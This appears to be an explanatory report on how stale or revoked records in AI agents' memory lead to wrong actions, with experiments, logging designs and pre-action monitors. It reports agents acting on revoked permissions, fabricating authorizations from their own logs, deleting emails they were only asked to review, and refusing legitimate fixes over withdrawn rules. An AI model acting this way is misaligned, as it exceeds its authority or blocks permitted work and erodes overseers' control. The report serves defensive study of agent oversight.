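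In tests on invented medical and university records, violations rose with the amount of stored history. Memory systems that searched widely and kept records for a long time had violation rates of about 30% to 50%, while one that favoured recent records mostly stayed between 10% and 20%. Most of the rise remained when the history was shuffled. These rates overstate the everyday risk because the requests had already caused problems in a pilot. Randomly chosen requests showed the same trend at lower rates. Many of the violations did not involve stale records, but in one that did, an agent used an old postcode after the current email thread had corrected it.

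The same design would work for the billing agent. The testers need a sandbox with dummy servers and a deployment file that names the current server, so the agent can do the job without any memory. They always ask the agent to release the same bug fix, and software checks which server received it. The testers then change one feature of the memory store at a time.

| What changes | Versions to compare | What stays the same |
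|---|---|---|
| Presence of memory | No memory, neutral notes only, full store | Request and deployment file |
| Number of old server notes | 0, 3 and 30 | Total text, with neutral notes making up the difference |
| Similarity | Old notes about billing, about reporting, or about office supplies | Number and length of notes |
| Age | Last move a week, three months or a year ago | Number and wording of notes |

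*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) uses similar controls, running five trials each with no memory, neutral memory and biased memory. The neutral memory is needed because even harmless text can affect an agent's behavior. In another of Al-Tawaha and colleagues' tests, adding up to 20,000 tokens of routine developer notes made agents more likely to expose passwords and other credentials in all seven combinations of model and platform.

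Older memory stores usually hold more records, so the effects of age and record count are easy to confuse. Testers can separate them by changing the dates in a copy of the store and setting the sandbox clock to match.

Each version needs many runs. If the agent picks the wrong server in 5% of releases, 20 independent runs have a 36% chance of showing no errors. It takes 59 runs without an error to be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%. The order of the notes should also vary between runs, because in Chattaraj and Raj's tests, changing only the wording and word order could determine whether a model succeeded.

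Testing the agent by asking "Where does billing deploy?" would take less work than running releases, but it would probably make the agent look better than it is. Zhu and colleagues found lower accuracy when a request depended on a remembered value without asking for it, such as a request to draft an email to "my gym". Most of the failed replies still looked complete, and only a minority asked the user for the missing detail. Since wrong answers rarely show signs of doubt, testers have to check the result itself.

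### A withdrawn restriction that few agents check

Many memory systems store provenance with each record, so an agent could in principle use it to find out that a rule has changed. Nakayashiki tested whether agents check it (*When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, 2026).

The agent starts with six one-line memories about a business with declining results. One is that a targeted discount lost customers and must not be used again. A later analysis withdrew this ban, but nobody updated the memory. The agent may check the sources of two memories, and if it checks the discount memory, it sees both the original record and the correction. A competitor then cuts its prices again, which makes the discount tempting, and the agent chooses one of five actions.

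Nakayashiki tested this on Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5, Haiku 4.5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, running 25 episodes per model in each condition. The models checked the discount memory in 20.1% of episodes, less often than the 33.3% expected from picking two memories at random. When the memory no longer mentioned the loss or the ban, the rate rose to 66.9%. Stating the restriction apparently makes the question look settled, though the study does not establish why the models chose as they did.

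The table gives the percentage of decisions that went against the current record after the ban was withdrawn. In the last column, the experimenter used one of the agent's two checks on the withdrawn rule.

| Test | Agent chose both checks | One check forced |
|---|---|---|
| First run | 77.3 | 3.3 |
| New wording | 74.7 | 2.0 |
| Choosing a supplier | 74.7 | 13.3 |
| Choosing a supplier, corrected | 76.0 | 2.7 |
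| Ten other models | 63.2 | 1.2 |

The first supplier test mistakenly gave the company three days to switch to a supplier that needed six weeks to start, and many agents cited the deadline as their reason for not switching. Nakayashiki fixed the faulty sentence and reran the test.

The models used the correction once they had it. In the first two runs, agents that chose to check the ban followed the current record in all 69 cases, while those that didn't check followed it in 3 of 231. When the ban still applied, the forced check changed the six original models' decisions by at most 2 points.

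A company can't copy the forced check, because it requires knowing which memory is out of date. Allowing more checks helped in a later experiment, where agents reached the withdrawn rule 17.0% of the time with two checks and 88.7% with four. Showing the date of the latest source record beside each memory produced no measurable improvement.

Nakayashiki told the agents to prefer checking memories that state a limit on one of the options, and the number of decisions that followed the current record rose from 16 of 150 to all 150. However, the memory store held three restrictions, and the outdated one happened to limit the tempting option. When agents given the instruction were allowed only one check, they found the outdated restriction 43.7% of the time, not far above the one in three expected if they chose a restriction at random. An agent with fifty restrictions would mostly check ones that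 still hold.

Such instructions may not carry over to other models either. In a follow-up study, *Plan Pointers and Record-Directive Form in Budgeted Verification of Inherited Agent Memory* (2026), Nakayashiki found that describing which record to check moved Claude Opus 5's decisions 100 points towards the current record, but moved Claude Fable 5.1's decisions away from it.

The 77% figure is weak evidence of how often working agents make this mistake, because the experimenter planted the outdated ban. Obeying a ban without checking it is also a sensible default. When the ban was still in force, the agents made the right decision in 149 of 150 cases.

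### Old restrictions and old permissions

Suppose the finance team changes how it closes the accounts and withdraws the rule against releasing changes to the billing system at year end. On 31 December an engineer asks for an urgent security fix, and the agent refuses because it finds the old rule in its memory. A stale memory can also make the agent allow a release it should refuse. If the agent remembers that one reviewer's approval is enough, it may release a change with one approval after the company has started requiring two.

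Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, included almost exactly this second case among nine scenarios. Each scenario had an old policy that permitted a harmful action and a new one that prohibited it. They put both in the store, marked the old one as revoked, and asked nine models to decide based on what the search returned. Two configurations returned the revoked policy, and both ranked it above its replacement every time. The table combines their results.

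| Protection | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|
| None | 43.1% |
| Instruction to disregard superseded facts | 37.2% |
| Check of the chosen action against current policy | 18.1% |
| Search that excludes revoked records | 0% |

The models received the two policies without dates or labels, so they had no reliable way to tell which was in force. The experiment therefore mainly tests the memory software. The average also combines scenarios with very different results. Agents took the unsafe action 81.0% of the time when their instructions didn't mention it and 12.9% when their instructions prohibited it.

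One of the two configurations was Mem0 with its default filter switched off. But the filter works only if the software has recorded the change. When Shen and colleagues described the new policy in ordinary text, Mem0 recorded the revocation in none of the nine scenarios, and Graphiti recorded it in four.

An agent can also restore an old permission by itself. In *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026) had one model keep a record of who could do what and another act on it. Repeating an expired permission in later messages raised the rate of false permissions from 0.5% to 17.5%. Once memory contained a false permission, the acting model used it in 99.0% of trials. After the experimenters corrected the memory, the acting model took the forbidden action in 1 of 390 trials.

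| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Agents obey a withdrawn restriction they haven't checked | Measured, in marketing and purchasing decisions |
| Agents act on a withdrawn permission that the search returns | Measured, including approval of software releases |
| The billing agent would refuse the December security fix | Inferred from the first result |
| People would notice the wrong refusal sooner than the wrong release | Inferred, with no direct test |

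The last inference assumes that the agent refuses openly. In Nakayashiki's test, agents chose a different action instead, which a supervisor could easily miss. The 77% and 43% figures also can't show which error is more common, because the two experiments differ in almost every respect.

Preventing unauthorised actions can also block legitimate ones. When Cerruti and colleagues kept only permissions whose cited sources all had the authority to grant them, unauthorised actions fell from 23.5% to 7.3%, but legitimate actions also fell, from 93.1% to 53.2%. Tests therefore need to include rules that still hold as well as rules that don't, just as MEMPROBE includes both valid updates and rumours. Otherwise an agent could pass by ignoring every restriction. Models do sometimes fail to follow instructions that still apply. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, Mittal (2026) found that models' compliance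 with formatting instructions fell by up to about 20 percentage points when they had other problems to solve. Making the instruction more prominent and repeating it at the end recovered most of the loss.

### Incidents outside the laboratory

In the closest documented case, Amazon publicly attributed one of several recent outages to an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a longer pattern of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting the document was written for. Amazon maintains that only one incident involved AI tools. Even on the broader account, the known stale record was a company document rather than an agent's own memory, and a person acted on the advice.

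Cerruti and colleagues cite another incident, from February 2026, in which an email agent deleted more than two hundred messages that its owner had only asked it to review. Its software had shortened the conversation history and lost the instruction to confirm before acting. The agent's failure was forgetting rather than interference from a stale memory, since it had no old record of an instruction to delete anything.

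No public report appears to document serious harm from an agent's own stale memory. Such harm may be rare, but companies may also lack the records to recognise it. *Always-On Agents* found that only 72 of the 435 works it reviewed dealt with authority, and almost none offered a way to check whether a permission was still current when the agent used it.

### Finding the record behind an action

If a November release goes to cedar, the supervisor needs to know what was in the agent's context at the time. Checking the memory store afterwards isn't enough, because the agent may since have added "Released billing to cedar, no errors".

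| What to log | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| The store just before the action | Did the agent have the dogwood note? |
| The query and the text that reached the model | Did the search return dogwood, and what came with it? |
| Each record's date, source and replacement | Had the software already retired cedar? |
| The command and its result | What did the agent do? |
| The model version and memory settings | Had anything else changed? |

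The first two rows distinguish a writing failure from a search or reading failure, as in the earlier retrieval experiments. Zhu and colleagues confirm the diagnosis by repairing one stage at a time. They first give the model the right records from the agent's own store. If it succeeds, the problem was in the search. If it succeeds only when given evidence from the original history, the agent had not stored that evidence properly.

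The model version matters because a provider may change a model without changing its name. Claude Sonnet 5 failed to check the withdrawn ban in 24% of episodes in Nakayashiki's first run and 64% when he repeated it, and he could not tell whether the model had changed between runs.

Even if the log shows cedar in the prompt, the cedar note may not have caused the command. *DriftGuard* (2026) tests for causation by neutralising one memory and comparing the agent's next action and what follows across paired runs. The supervisor could replay the release several times with the cedar note and several times with a neutral note in its place. Deleting the note would let another record into the search results, so the replay would change two things at once.

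The log must also show what each permission depends on. In an example from *ResidualAuth* (2026), an administrator gives a manager access to a channel, and the manager shares it with an agent. The agent then receives a second permission, either from the administrator or from the same manager. A list of current permissions looks the same in both cases. But if the administrator later revokes the manager's access, the agent keeps its own only if the second permission came from the administrator.

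A monitor can use the same information to give a warning before the agent acts. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built one that examines the request and the retrieved records before the model answers. It caught 97.0% of violations in the medical test and 98.4% in the university test, but its overall scores imply that about half of its warnings were false. That may be acceptable if a warning triggers a quick check of the live system, but less so if every warning interrupts an engineer.

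An agent's action log should stay out of its working memory. When Cerruti and colleagues fed an agent's log back into its memory, the model created 171 permission records based only on the agent's own actions, compared with 4 after neutral updates. The agent also carried out legitimate requests 14.3 percentage points less often than the control.

### Keeping evidence away from the agent

After the faulty release, an engineer might delete the cedar note to prevent a repeat, but that would also delete the evidence of what went wrong. Automatic deletion can remove the evidence before anyone knows there is a fault. According to GitHub's documentation, its coding assistant, Copilot, deletes facts from memory if they go unused for 28 days. If a note misled the agent in May and no one noticed until August, an investigator would need a copy from somewhere else.

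Copilot handles stale memories mainly by having the agent check them. It stores each fact with references to the lines of code that support it, and tells the agent to check those lines before using the fact (GitHub, 2026). This avoids having to choose two memories out of six. GitHub tested the method with false memories whose references pointed to irrelevant or nonexistent code. It reports that agents consistently found the contradictions, but gives no counts.

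GitHub's later announcement, *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026), claims more than the published test supports when it says that stale context is "never used". A missing line of code is easier to spot than one whose meaning has changed, and a rule about how many people must approve a release may not be in the code at all.

Archiving keeps the old record but removes it from the agent's normal searches. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Using agent memory*, every change to a memory creates an immutable version, and the agent's reads and writes appear in the session's event stream. The guide also shows how to move an old memory into a folder called "archive", but an agent with access to the store can still open that folder or find it in a search. Putting old notes in a separate store that the agent's sessions don't load would prevent this.

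Users also need to know whether a memory they remove is actually deleted. According to Microsoft's *Use memory with agents in VS Code*, asking the agent to forget a cloud memory only lowers its rating, and permanent deletion requires a separate setting. Lowering the rating preserves the memory as evidence, but a user who asked the agent to forget a password could easily think the password was gone. For secrets and personal data, Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes how to redact content from a memory's history.

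Original records are also useful for repairing memory. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes regularly comparing the working memory with a permanent record of events. Cerruti and colleagues tested a related method in which the model rebuilt its list of permissions from the full history after every three batches of messages. On average, unauthorised actions fell from 27.7% to 4.3%, while legitimate actions rose slightly. However, the model had to read up to three times as much text, and the benefit could fade quickly. In one test, the rate of unauthorised actions was 2.5% when the rebuild came after the misleading messages, but 48.1% when two ordinary updates followed the rebuild. For the billing agent, the safest time to rebuild would be just before a release.
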